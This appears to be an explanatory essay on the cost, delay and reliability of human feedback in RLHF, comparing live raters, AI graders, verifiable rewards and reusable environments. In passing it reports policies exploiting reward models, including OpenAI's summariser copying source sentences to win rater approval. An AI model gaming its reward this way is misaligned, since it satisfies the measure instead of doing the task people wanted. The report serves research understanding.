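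Old comparisons are still useful when training restarts, because the new policy will probably write some of the same kinds of answers as its predecessors along the way, and the old judgements help the reward model score them. Bai and colleagues therefore mixed new comparisons with all the earlier ones. They also showed raters answers from several snapshots of the policy at once, taken from different stages and iterations, because reinforcement learning makes a policy's outputs less varied and comparisons between near-identical answers would have done little to improve the reward model.

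Meta used even more old data. It trained the Llama 2 helpfulness reward model on its own helpfulness comparisons plus an equal amount of data drawn from its safety comparisons and from public datasets. The public datasets contained judgements of other models' outputs and of text written by people. Meta saw no harm from including them and thought they might make the reward model harder to exploit. The new comparisons corrected and added to the older judgements but did not replace them.

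For most of the Llama 2 project, Meta also used the judgements to train the policy without a policy gradient. It used rejection sampling, in which the policy writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model selects the best, and the policy learns to imitate it. Meta added PPO only after the fourth version. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, wrote all the answers for rejection sampling, so the smaller models learned from off-policy answers.

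Relying only on the newest data can make a model worse at some tasks. Meta trained the project's third version solely on answers from the second, and found that it had become worse at writing rhyming poems. For later versions, the researchers included the best answers from all earlier iterations. They report a considerable improvement but give no figures. The problem came from the answers the model was trained to imitate rather than the age of the human judgements, but a reward model trained only on the latest batch could plausibly lose distinctions learned from earlier ones in a similar way.

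With Llama 3, Meta moved further from conventional reinforcement learning. It tried PPO but found that DPO needed less computation for large models and gave better results, especially on following instructions. Meta trained the reward model on every usable comparison collected so far, but used mainly the latest batches for DPO because their answers were most like the current policy's.

Llama 3's DPO updates used fairly fresh human judgements but no fresh rollouts, because DPO reuses answers that raters have already compared. Reasoning training with verifiable rewards does the reverse, generating fresh rollouts without fresh human judgements.

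### How AI graders and programs replaced raters

Developers moved away from periodic human feedback even though it worked. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes repeated collection, which it calls "iterated" or "online" RLHF, as effective but expensive and time-consuming. Developers replaced much of it with two cheaper sources of reward.

The earlier substitute was an AI grader that applies written principles. The grader compares two outputs and picks the one that better follows a given principle, such as a rule against helping with crimes. Its choices can train a reward model just as human raters' choices would. Anthropic introduced a version of this method, constitutional AI, in 2022. *CAMEL* (2026), a paper on reward models, describes a broad move from human feedback to AI judges and to models that criticise their own outputs against principles.

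AI graders made very large datasets affordable. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), another survey, lists 20,000 human comparisons in WebGPT, an OpenAI dataset of answers to questions. OpenHermesPreferences, which a model labelled, has about a million comparisons. Both datasets give a developer static judgements on the outputs of other models.

An AI grader can also score every rollout as soon as it is generated, which no team of human raters could do. But the human input still dates from when people wrote the grader's principles and provided the data used to build it.

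Some teams have never collected human feedback themselves. Lambert writes in his textbook chapter *Preference Data* that many newcomers to RLHF use AI feedback or ready-made reward models because human data is so difficult to organise.

The other substitute was the verifiable reward, which became prominent from about 2024. It appealed partly because optimisation can continue for longer before the reward becomes misleading. In August 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the reward model in RLHF "just a vibe check" (quoted in Willison, 2024). He argued that it measures what looks good to raters and that a policy soon learns to exploit it, whereas in a game the reward for winning is the actual objective. He also asked how anyone could give an objective reward for summarising an article or telling a joke.

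Meta's work on code for Llama 3 shows why programs were an attractive source of feedback. The researchers found that training the largest model on its own solutions didn't help and could make it worse. They then checked the solutions with error-detection tools and tests the model wrote itself. When a solution failed, the model received the error messages and tried again. About 20% of solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision. Only dialogues that passed every check entered the training data.

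The procedure produced about a million programming dialogues. Meta acknowledged that intensive human annotation could in theory have fixed the same faults. But generated data was cheaper, more plentiful and not limited by the raters' expertise. Training on these dialogues was imitation learning, though the same tests could supply verifiable rewards.

In May 2025, the *Qwen3 Technical Report* described rule-based rewards as widely used for reasoning and recommended them for checking whether responses follow instructions and formats. Lambert gives the example of an instruction to write a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with the letter g. A program can check the first letters but not whether the poem is any good.

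The Qwen team therefore combined several rewards in its final stage of general reinforcement learning. Rules scored responses that a program could check. For questions with a reference answer, an older language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared the policy's response with the reference. For other questions, a reward model trained on human preferences gave the score.

Human judgement therefore remained in the pipeline for the open-ended questions where it is hardest to replace. In describing this reward, the team doesn't give the age of the preference data or identify the models whose outputs people compared, so the feedback could have been static or periodic.

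### Human judgements in agent training

The shift matters most for agents, whose rollouts involve many steps of tool use and take much longer to assess. Meta used human raters to teach Llama 3 to use tools, and published one of the clearest accounts of human feedback on this kind of work.

Raters judged one message at a time, choosing between two possible next messages, such as two ways to call a search engine. If both had major problems, they edited one. The model then continued the conversation from the chosen or edited message. Raters could not rank or change what the tools returned. Meta began with single tool calls and progressed to data analysis and tasks with several steps.

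Having the rater repair or select every message gives precise feedback on each decision, but it also puts the conversation on a better path than the policy would have taken alone. The rater may never see how the policy behaves after a mistake of its own goes uncorrected, or how it describes the result at the end. The individual messages may be on-policy, but the finished conversation is not a rollout in the reinforcement learning sense, because the policy and the rater produced it together.

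Meta found it largely impractical to have people annotate long documents, because the reading was so slow and tedious, so it relied mainly on synthetic data. The long-context examples in Llama 3's fine-tuning data averaged about 37,000 tokens of context. If a token is three quarters of a word, that is around 28,000 words, or nearly two hours of reading at 240 words a minute. The answers in Llama 3's human comparisons averaged only 284 tokens, which takes about a minute to read.

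Two years earlier, researchers at DeepMind had tried periodic feedback on complete episodes of agent behaviour. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an agent that followed instructions to build towers in a simulated environment. The researchers collected 55,000 episodes from an agent trained by imitation, gathered human feedback on them, and fitted a reward model to that feedback. They trained a new agent against this model and repeated the cycle once with additional data. The experiment covered one kind of task, and the researchers left open how best to alternate between training and collecting human feedback.

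For longer tasks, developers can have an AI grader score the rollout against a rubric. A rubric for a data-analysis task might award points for using the right dataset, reporting the failed steps and reaching a conclusion that the numbers support. This suits reinforcement learning much better than having a person spend two hours reading each attempt, but it provides periodic human feedback only if someone keeps revising the rubric based on current rollouts.

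The Qwen team describes agent training in which the policy completes whole sequences of interactions and receives real feedback from the environment. Developers have published far less about people's role in such training. Outsiders generally can't tell how many complete rollouts people read, whether the policy being trained produced them, or whether the readers' opinions changed the reward.

### What developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

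Lambert says the human share of current preference data is unknown, and he considers the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. He finds that, as of 2026, no developer has released an open model with both fully open human preference data and an account of how they collected it.

According to Lambert, NVIDIA's HelpSteer collections, including *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), are the largest recent sets of human preferences that a developer has released for its models.

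Anthropic's disclosures became less specific after 2022. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers reveal about their data, notes that Anthropic mentioned adding non-English human feedback for Claude 2, released in 2023. The survey found no information on the scale of human feedback for any of the later models it covered, so it is unclear whether Anthropic kept collecting judgements every week or stopped.

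The lack of published reports is weak evidence that laboratories stopped the practice. Lambert writes that data vendors' standard contracts often forbid customers to release the data openly, and that professional workforces currently produce the datasets for the most popular language models. Much of that work may not involve judging outputs, though, since Lambert says the other main use of human data today is writing prompts and challenging tasks.

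Published research is an equally poor guide to how laboratories train the models they release. Asghari and colleagues tested their live algorithm on simulated choices. Their work shows that Google DeepMind is studying the method, but it is not evidence that Google trains its Gemini models with live raters.

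## The cost, delay and unpredictability of live raters

The cost of raters explains much of why laboratories stop at periodic feedback. In a hypothetical run of 1,000 updates with 2,048 rollouts each, judging every rollout would take about 2.05 million judgements. If the rollouts are chat answers that take two minutes each to judge, and raters earn $30 an hour, the judgements would cost about $2 million. If they are agent tasks that take an hour each to judge, and the raters are experts who earn $100 an hour, the cost would be about $205 million.

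Two minutes is realistic for answers as short as those Meta collected for Llama 3, which take about a minute to read. The hour for agent tasks is a guess. A rater might check a small code change in ten minutes but need most of a day to check a long data analysis.

### What the judgements would cost

Recent wages are close to the invented ones. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, an article from the Swedish business news site Dagens PS, gives an average wage of $31 an hour for AI trainers. The figure comes from Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce and check training data for AI laboratories, which compiled pay data from several job sites. The job board AITraining.jobs found a median of $50 an hour among 3,262 advertised rates in *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026). Its page *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026) gives a median of $60 for people who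 evaluate code.

Mercor's experts earn more. The company's website listed their average pay as $86 an hour in January (Fortune, 2026) and later as $111 (Dagens PS).

A laboratory also pays the vendor's margin. Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, reports that 60% to 70% of Mercor's gross revenue goes to its contractors. If that share holds for each project, the laboratory pays between $1.43 and $1.67 for every dollar the contractors receive.

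| Rater | Hourly wage | Run | Total wages | Price to the laboratory, with Mercor's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average AI trainer | $31 | Chat | $2.1 million | $3.0–3.5 million |
| Median advertised job | $50 | Chat | $3.4 million | $4.9–5.7 million |
| Median code evaluator | $60 | Agent tasks | $123 million | $176–205 million |
| Average Mercor expert, January 2026 | $86 | Agent tasks | $176 million | $252–294 million |
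| Average Mercor expert, later in 2026 | $111 | Agent tasks | $227 million | $325–379 million |

These totals are rough. According to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, the best-paying platform for US workers typically advertises 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work, and 12.5 times as much in law, medicine and finance. The wages also cover work other than judging, since Mercor's experts spend part of their time writing problems that a model will get wrong. But the conclusion would hold even if the wage estimate were quite wrong. Judging every rollout costs a few million dollars for chat and a few hundred million for long agent tasks.

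AI graders are far cheaper. Suppose, again for illustration, that a grader costs $3 per million tokens it reads and $15 per million it writes. For a chat answer it might read 1,000 tokens and write 300, which costs 0.75 cents, or about $15,000 for the whole run. For an agent task it might read 100,000 tokens and write 2,000, which costs 33 cents, or about $680,000 for the run. A human judgement costs more than 100 times as much for the chat answer and more than 300 times as much for the agent task.

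Human judgements would probably also cost more than the computing. At $2 per chip per hour, computing for the chat run would cost about $17,000 if it used 256 chips and took two minutes per update. Computing for the agent run would cost about $4.1 million if it used 2,048 chips and took an hour per update. The agent run would need more than a hundred thousand chips before its computing cost as much as the $227 million in wages.

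However, cost alone doesn't rule out live feedback, because raters don't have to judge every rollout. Ziegler and colleagues paid for about one judgement per 33 rollouts. At that ratio, wages for the agent run would fall to about $7 million.

### How long each update would wait

Five hundred raters working at the same time need about eight minutes to judge a batch of 2,048 chat answers and about four hours to judge a batch of agent tasks. Over 1,000 updates, the waiting adds up to about 6 days for chat and 171 days for agent tasks, assuming the raters never stop.

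In a synchronous system, the simplest arrangement, the chips generate a batch, wait for all the rewards, update the policy and start again. With two minutes of computing and eight of waiting, the chips in the chat run would be idle 80% of the time. The agent run, with one hour of computing and four of waiting, has the same ratio, and its idle chips would cost about $17 million. That is small compared with the wages, but it grows with the number of chips, so a laboratory with ten times as many would waste about $170 million.

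The wait would be longer than these averages, because a synchronous system can't proceed until the last reward arrives. If one rater picks up a difficult rollout near the end of the batch and spends three hours on it, all 2,048 chips sit idle until that rater finishes.

Even without raters, developers have to wait during training because some rollouts take much longer to generate than others. Many now avoid the wait with asynchronous training, which runs rollouts and updates on separate chips. Raters could fit into the same system. While they judge one batch, the chips would generate the next batches and train the model on earlier ones.

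But asynchronous training doesn't make the raters faster. If 500 people need about four hours to judge each batch of agent tasks, 1,000 updates still take 171 days. The laboratory saves only the 42 days of computing that now happen while the raters work. To keep the chips fully busy, it would need 2,048 raters at once, each judging one rollout an hour.

### How old a rollout can be

Asynchronous training makes rollouts off-policy. Engineers measure how far a rollout lags behind the current policy by counting updates. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) divides this lag into updates made while the policy is still generating the rollout and updates made between the rollout's completion and its use. Updates made while a rater has the rollout count toward the second part.

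Reading time may be the smaller part of the delay in getting a label. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that when raters worked during training, a label typically came back about 30 minutes after the model had produced the sample. At two minutes per update, a 30-minute turnaround is a lag of 15 updates, and about 31,000 rollouts would be awaiting labels at any moment. If raters stop work for 16 hours overnight while the chips keep running, the lag is 16 updates in the agent run and 480 in the chat run.

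Researchers have recently measured how much lag training can tolerate, though with rewards that programs compute rather than human judgements. A lag of a few updates seems fairly harmless. *DORA* (2026), which describes an asynchronous training system, compares rollouts from the current policy with rollouts one update old. The current ones passed 58.9% of the time and the older ones 55.6%, but the gap disappeared when the researchers compared problems of equal difficulty. Hard problems lead to longer answers, which are more likely to still be in progress when an update arrives. The comparison shows that slightly old rollouts are about as good as new ones, but it doesn't directly test what the policy learns from them.

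Li and colleagues tested how lag affects learning by training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with different limits on lag. Larger limits slowed early training, and a limit of 8 updates slowed it most.

Greater lag can ruin a training run. In *GAC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores each rollout against other attempts at the same prompt. The synchronous run was stable. With lags of 8, 16 and 32 updates, reward and accuracy collapsed around steps 220, 150 and 130 respectively, and none of these runs recovered.

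Their explanation is that old rollouts keep pushing the policy in a direction it has already moved. Successive updates point in almost unrelated directions in synchronous training, but in similar directions when rollouts lag, so the policy overshoots.

How much lag is safe depends on the size of each update, which the developer sets through the learning rate. In Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, the chips that generate rollouts receive the new policy only once every $S$ updates, and the learning rate is $\eta$. For Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, the boundary between stable and collapsing runs followed

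$$S\,\eta \approx \text{constant}$$

Runs stayed stable when the product of the learning rate and the interval was at most $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$, and collapsed when it was $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ or above. Doubling the interval therefore means halving the learning rate to keep the product the same. This limits how much asynchronous training can help when raters are slow, since a policy that takes steps half as large will probably need more of them, and each step needs judgements.

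Song and colleagues also found that an unstable run can look healthy for a long time. Their Llama runs that collapsed did so after a number of updates inversely proportional to the learning rate, from 32 at the highest rate to 320 at the lowest. A laboratory that judged every rollout in the hypothetical agent run would have paid about $73 million in wages by update 320. The interval $S$ didn't affect the timing in these runs, whereas Xu and colleagues saw earlier collapses at greater lags, so researchers don't agree on how to predict when a run will fail.

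Corrections can greatly extend the limit. Xu and colleagues' method compares each update with the previous one. If the two are too closely aligned, it shrinks the part they share, and in extreme cases it skips the update. This restored stability even at high lag. *COPC* (2026) adjusts both the weight of an old rollout and the estimate of how good it was. Its gains on mathematics with tools and on search persisted at a lag of 64 updates, and training ran 1.7 times as fast as synchronous PPO.

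If those results carry over to human judgements, a lag of 64 updates allows about two hours for each chat judgement and more than two and a half days for each agent judgement. Agent tasks are easier to schedule than a four-hour wait would make them seem, because their updates are slow too. A 30-minute turnaround would be fast enough for the chat run, but a night without raters would exceed the two-hour limit.

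Li and colleagues keep the lag down by rejecting some completed rollouts when too many are waiting, and they matched synchronous training with 47.1% less chip time. Rejecting a rollout wastes a little computing, but rejecting one that an expert has spent an hour judging also wastes $111, so a laboratory would want to reject rollouts before sending them to raters. Li and colleagues also warn that rejecting by age alone tends to remove the harder problems, because their rollouts take longer to generate. Human judgement would add to that bias, since raters also take longer over difficult work.

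### What happened when OpenAI tried it

The closest published trial of live rating is still Ziegler and colleagues' online runs. For summaries of news articles and Reddit posts, raters preferred the online model's output to the offline model's about 65% of the time when each was trained on 60,000 labels. On two simpler tasks, continuing a story in a cheerful or a descriptive style, the two methods did equally well, and 5,000 labels were enough.

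The researchers nevertheless decided against doing it again, for three reasons.

The software was one source of delay. Label collection, reward model training and policy training ran together as a single distributed system, so a bug in any part stopped everything, which slowed development considerably.

They also struggled to diagnose machine learning problems, because they couldn't change one component while holding the others constant. Often they could debug an online run only by switching to offline training for a while, fixing the fault there, and switching back.

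The third and most serious reason was quality control. Scale AI, which supplied the raters, had to adapt its checks to a system that needed answers within half an hour. By the time the company identified a poor rater, the reward model might already have learned from that person's labels. Drops in quality often went unnoticed until a run had finished.

The researchers had told raters to penalise inaccuracy, and the summarisation policy learned to copy sentences from the source because copied sentences are usually accurate. By the end it copied whole sentences 71% of the time from Reddit posts and 98% of the time from news articles. Raters who checked mainly for copying could work quickly, and they preferred these summaries to human-written ones, which the researchers thought were better. The researchers said they missed the problem partly because quality control is difficult during live collection.

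Live raters also made the results hard to verify. Training runs vary by chance, so researchers normally repeat them, but repeating these runs meant paying for new labels. Ziegler and colleagues admit that the online method's advantage on one automatic measure of summary quality could be largely noise. Raters even preferred the Reddit summaries from a model trained on 30,000 labels to those from one trained on 60,000.

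Raters who read outputs during training can catch a disaster early, but only if someone acts on what they see. In one accident at OpenAI, a code change reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy learned to produce what raters disliked. This would normally have led to gibberish, but the bug also reversed the KL penalty, so the text stayed fluent. The raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the policy soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. OpenAI suggested giving every rater a way to halt training, like the cord Toyota workers can pull to stop the production line.

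Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting feedback periodically in large batches instead of live, and freezing the reward model while the policy trains. The vendor can then take as long as it needs to check each batch, and if something goes wrong, the developer can examine one component at a time. They cited an earlier dialogue study in which live and batched training performed about equally well in simulation.

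Software is less of an obstacle than it was in 2019, because the asynchronous systems of 2025 and 2026 already coordinate generation, scoring and updates across thousands of chips. But careless raters are still harder to deal with in live training than in batched collection, where a developer who finds one can delete that person's labels before training the reward model. In live training, the policy has already learned from those labels, so undoing the damage means going back to an earlier checkpoint and discarding the judgements of everything the policy has produced since.

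### Shifts, turnover and changing standards

Keeping 500 raters at work around the clock takes 2,100 people on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays or sick leave. Different people therefore rate the policy at different hours, and their standards may differ. If the night shift scores more generously than the day shift, average reward rises every night, and a developer can't tell at first whether the policy has improved.

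Differences between raters can also distort the updates. Suppose the policy makes four equally good attempts at a task. A generous rater gives two of them 8 out of 10, and a strict rater gives the other two 6. If the baseline for each attempt is the average score of the other three, the first two get +1.33 and the last two −1.33. The policy then learns to imitate whatever distinguished the first pair, which may be only chance. If one rater scores all four attempts, the rater's strictness cancels out. But for agent tasks, at an hour per attempt, this raises the shortest possible wait from one hour to four.

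Laboratories cannot easily reschedule raters to suit a training run. According to Lambert, vendors book raters for high-demand subjects such as mathematics and coding weeks in advance, so a team that falls behind can't simply ask its raters to come back next month. In his example of a six-week contract worth about $500,000, the first weeks go largely to calibration, the developer discards more of the early data than the later data, and the raters' best work arrives near the end. A team that isn't ready by then may have to keep collecting judgements on a model it has little confidence in.

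In live training, the calibration period would overlap with the run's early updates. The raters' least reliable judgements would then shape the policy before anyone knows, at least for language models, what behaviour the raters will need to correct.

The raters' working conditions can change too. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes an anonymous communications expert who was working for a leading AI laboratory through a vendor when the client drastically cut the time allowed for each task. She lost her pay for tasks that ran over, and the number of people on the project tripled. This is a single account, but a similar change partway through a live run would alter the reward even if the written instructions stayed the same. Hurried raters would presumably check less and rely more on first impressions.

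Some raters use AI to critique the AI they are paid to evaluate. Mercor requires its contractors to install time-tracking software, partly to prevent this, and a company spokeswoman told Mint, in *Job seekers find a new source of income*, that the company had caught some contractors doing it. The laboratory then pays human wages for an AI's judgments without knowing which AI made them.

### How much disagreement costs

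Even careful raters often disagree. In the InstructGPT project, Ouyang and colleagues found that the raters who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group who did the same task but produced none of the training data agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. This is mildly reassuring about turnover, since the new group was at least as consistent as the original one.

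Bai and colleagues report about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its raters. This figure is sometimes compared with the ones above, but it doesn't measure agreement among the raters. Anthropic chose its raters mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and didn't screen them for agreement.

A simple model shows what such figures mean for cost. Assume that one of two outputs is really better, that each rater picks it with probability $p$, and that raters make mistakes independently. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

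$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad 2a - 1 = (2p-1)^2$$

Now count a choice of output A as +1 and a choice of output B as −1. If A is better, a perfect rater always gives +1, while the average from real raters is $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$. The signal is weaker by that factor, but the random variation from one rollout to the next is about as large as before. Since averaging over $n$ judgements reduces noise only by $\sqrt{n}$, the number of judgements needed grows by

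$$\frac{1}{(2p-1)^2} = \frac{1}{2a-1}$$

If raters agree with each other 73% of the time, each is right about 84% of the time, and the developer needs 2.2 times as many judgements as with perfect raters. At 63% agreement, it needs 3.8 times as many.

| Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Judgements needed, compared with perfect raters |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's separate group, with one another | 77.3% | 1.8 times |
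| InstructGPT's training raters, with one another | 72.6% | 2.2 times |
| Anthropic's researchers with its raters | About 63% | At least 3.8 times |

The last row is marked "at least" because the researchers may have been more accurate than the raters. If the two groups were equally accurate, the multiple is 3.8. If the researchers were always right, the raters were right only 63% of the time, and the multiple is about 15.

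Ziegler and colleagues report lower agreement for choices among four outputs, where guessing would produce 25%. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. They agreed with the raters 38% of the time on cheerful story continuations and 46% on Reddit summaries.

A multiple of 2.2 would raise wages for the invented chat run from $2.1 million to $4.7 million, and a multiple of 3.8 would raise wages for the invented agent run from $227 million to more than $860 million. A developer could avoid the extra cost by accepting noisier updates, but the policy would then learn less from each one. No one knows whether these rates apply to agent tasks. Raters might agree more about whether a program works than about which of two chat answers reads better, or they might agree less because each notices different faults in a long piece of work.

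The calculation also treats all disagreement as error, but some of it is a real difference in preference. If 60% of people prefer a bulleted list and 40% prefer paragraphs, two raters will agree only 52% of the time even if nobody makes a mistake. The formula would then require 25 times as many judgements. Those would confirm that most people prefer lists, but lists would still be worse for the other 40%. And when opinion is so evenly divided, a new shift of raters can have the opposite majority, which would reverse the direction of training.

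OpenAI suggested asking raters for something less ambiguous. A rater could describe or correct the faults in summaries instead of choosing the better one. Two raters who disagree about which summary is better overall, because one cares more about omissions and the other about style, may still agree that each has found a real fault. This approach would probably improve agreement, but it takes longer than choosing, so it adds cost and delay.

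### What more money would fix

Researchers have been too sceptical about the cost of human feedback before. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on Atari games, recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that most machine learning researchers he talked to before then thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. A few hours of rater time per task turned out to be enough. Laboratories now spend billions of dollars on computing and large sums on human data, so they may accept a price that looks absurd to a university.

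Money can overcome the cost of live raters more easily than their delay or unpredictability. Dagens PS reports that Mercor's gross revenue passed an annual rate of $2 billion in June 2026 and that the company pays its experts more than $4 million a day. Judging every rollout in the hypothetical agent run would cost about a third of that daily amount for 171 days. A large laboratory could afford this once for an important model, but could hardly afford it for the many trial runs before the final one unless the expense could be spread across several models.

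Money can shorten the wait only up to a point. Beyond 2,048 raters at once, extra people have nothing to do, and an hour's reading still takes an hour, unless several people divide a rollout between them. Running 2,048 raters around the clock requires about 8,600 people on 40-hour weeks. Sacra says that Mercor has more than 30,000 contractors active each week and that a single project can employ 5,000 or more, so this project would be very large but perhaps not impossible. Finding experts in the right subject is harder. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says that laboratories want three to four times as many experts as the company can supply. With experts that scarce, much of any extra spending goes into raising wages or hiring raters away from other laboratories.

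Unpredictability is the hardest of these problems to reduce by spending more. A laboratory can reduce random error by paying for second opinions, better training and people to check the raters' work. But hiring thousands of raters quickly makes it harder to train and check each one, and paying more doesn't make people with different preferences agree. Checking also takes time. If the laboratory holds judgements back until they are checked, the policy has to wait or learn from older rollouts. If it uses them immediately, it finds the mistakes after the policy has learned from them.

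## What can be reused when the next model arrives

Live raters would be easier to afford if a laboratory could spread their cost over several models. Laboratories can do this with environments, which package a task with its tools and its scoring method. The case for spending on environments instead of judgements has four steps:

1. An environment can score any policy. If the task is to repair a program and a test checks the repair, the same test works for every model that attempts it.
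2. A judgement applies to one output of one policy, or to one pair of outputs.
3. The next model produces different outputs.
4. Spending on environments therefore accumulates, because each new model can train on everything the laboratory has bought so far. Spending on judgements doesn't, because each new model needs new ones.

The conclusion depends on how quickly judgements and environments lose their value. A judgement of an old model's output still contains some information about what people want, and a task that challenged last year's model may be too easy for this year's.

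### The break-even point

Suppose a set of environments costs $E$ and a developer uses it in $n$ training runs, with upkeep of $u$ per run. Judgements cost $L$ for the first run. If a share $\rho$ of them stays useful, the developer has to replace only the rest, so from the second run on they cost $L(1-\rho)$ per run. The two cost the same when

$$L(1-\rho) = \frac{E}{n} + u \quad\Rightarrow\quad \rho = 1 - \frac{E/n + u}{L}$$

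Suppose the environments cost $1 million, serve 30 runs and need $50,000 of upkeep per run, while the judgements cost $500,000, like the six-week contract in Lambert's example. The environments then cost $83,333 per run, including upkeep. Judgements match that cost only if about 83% of them stay useful from one run to the next, or 86% if we count the first run, when the developer pays for every judgement. If no judgements stay useful, 30 runs cost $15 million with judgements and $2.5 million with environments.

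The result is sensitive to the number of runs and the upkeep:

| Runs | Upkeep per run | Environment cost per run | Share of judgements that must stay useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $50,000 | $83,333 | 83% |
| 5 | $50,000 | $250,000 | 50% |
| 2 | $50,000 | $550,000 | None, because new judgements are cheaper |
| 30 | $300,000 | $333,333 | 33% |

Upkeep of $50,000 would replace 5% of the environments before each run, and $300,000 would replace 30%.

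The formula compares costs but doesn't account for what each kind of reward can measure. A developer who wants better poems, for example, can't replace raters with tests. An environment can use an AI grader for such tasks, but that makes it less reusable, because each new policy may learn a different way to write answers that the grader overrates. The developer therefore has to recheck the grader with every model.

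### What environments cost

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the AI and chip industries, reports that copies of websites for training agents often cost about $20,000 each. At that price, the $1 million in the example would buy fifty. OpenAI bought hundreds of these copies for ChatGPT Agent. According to SemiAnalysis, laboratories buy the copies once and reuse them for future models. It says they also keep the logs of earlier runs and use them in other stages of training.

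Environments can also be used for evaluation, generating synthetic data and training smaller models to imitate larger ones, according to Brown (2025) in *RL Environments at Scale*, a talk about the work of the AI company Prime Intellect. If several teams use the same environment, the cost to each is lower than the formula gives.

Estimates of total spending on environments vary widely. Barber and Denain, in a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. The investment firm Wing VC, in *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, puts Anthropic's spending with companies focused on coding and computer use at tens of millions of dollars a year. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because the first is for spending that was only discussed and the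 second covers only some suppliers.

A task's lifetime is harder to establish than its price. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that developers use each task five times across research and production runs, and calls this estimate conservative. Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in claiming a long lifetime. Five runs would lower the break-even share in the example from 83% to 50%. But some of those runs would be experiments on a single model, so five runs could cover only one or two generations of models.

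Reusing a task also costs money. Mechanize assumes 64 attempts per task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and a price of $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480 per run and $2,400 over five runs. A laboratory that could generate tokens for a third of that price would still spend $800 over five runs. A developer therefore saves little by keeping a poor task just because it has already paid for it.

The price of environments may fall. In *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion* (The Information), Palazzolo argues that the startups selling them have no lasting advantage over their competitors, and notes that Anthropic has tried many suppliers. The startups hire experts in medicine, law and software engineering, and build copies of applications such as Salesforce and Excel. Much of what a laboratory spends on environments therefore still pays for human expertise, but the experts work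 on tasks and their scoring instead of judging a particular model.

### How well old judgements carry over

A developer can reuse an old reward model as it is, or train a new one on the old judgements. The second approach seems to work much better.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, used 17 different reward models to train one policy, an 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3. The Allen Institute for AI made Tulu 3 from Meta's base model Llama 3.1, and Meta made its own chat model, Llama 3.1 Instruct, from the same base. The researchers built some reward models on Tulu 3 and others on Llama 3.1 Instruct. They trained them on a set of judgements collected for Tulu 3, on a public collection called Skywork, or on both. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before PPO. These are the averages after PPO, leaving out three reward models that the researchers had deliberately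 trained on reversed judgements:

| Reward model built on | Judgements | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | Tulu 3 set, alone or with Skywork | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu 3 | Skywork alone | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Tulu 3 set, alone or with Skywork | 54.5–56.4 |

The policy improved little when it trained against the reward models built on Llama, even though these had the three highest accuracy scores of all 17. They were also the best at choosing one of sixteen answers written by the untrained policy. Training may have exposed errors in the reward models that the untrained policy's answers had not revealed, but Malik and colleagues didn't establish the mechanism.

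A high accuracy score is therefore weak evidence that last year's reward model will work with this year's policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse policies. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models ranked the outputs of their own base model, or of its close relatives, somewhat higher than other reward models did. If a laboratory switched to a new family of models but kept its old reward model, that reward model would probably favour outputs like the old family's.

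The judgements themselves transferred better. When the researchers used only the Tulu 3 judgements, reward models built on Tulu 3 improved the policy by 5.4 to 6.6 points, and the one built on Llama improved it by 2.3 points. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a good reward model instead of using the finished model. Copying the recipe takes some computing but no new raters.

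Lambert, who co-wrote the paper, cites it in his textbook as evidence that judgements of outputs from closely related models work better than those of outputs pooled from many models. He adds that the need for on-policy data is "not well documented". The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the Tulu 3 judgements compared outputs from a wide pool of models that included Tulu 3 itself. GPT-4o made those judgements, so the experiment doesn't show how human ones would transfer.

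*HelpSteer3-Preference* shows that human judgements of other models' answers can greatly improve a policy even when raters never judge the policy's own answers. NVIDIA collected 40,476 judgements of answers from 17 models, none of which was a Llama. It used the English-language judgements to train a reward model built on Llama 3.3, then trained Llama 3.3 against that reward model. Llama 3.3's score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts, rose from 62.4 to 87.0.

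NVIDIA also trained the same policy against an older reward model, which it had built on Llama 3.1 using its previous collection of judgements. This raised the Arena Hard score to 80.7, achieving 74% of the improvement from the new reward model. The share was 79% on MT Bench, which tests two-turn conversations, and 85% on WildBench, which uses a broader mix of user requests. These shares are close to the 83% break-even point in the example.

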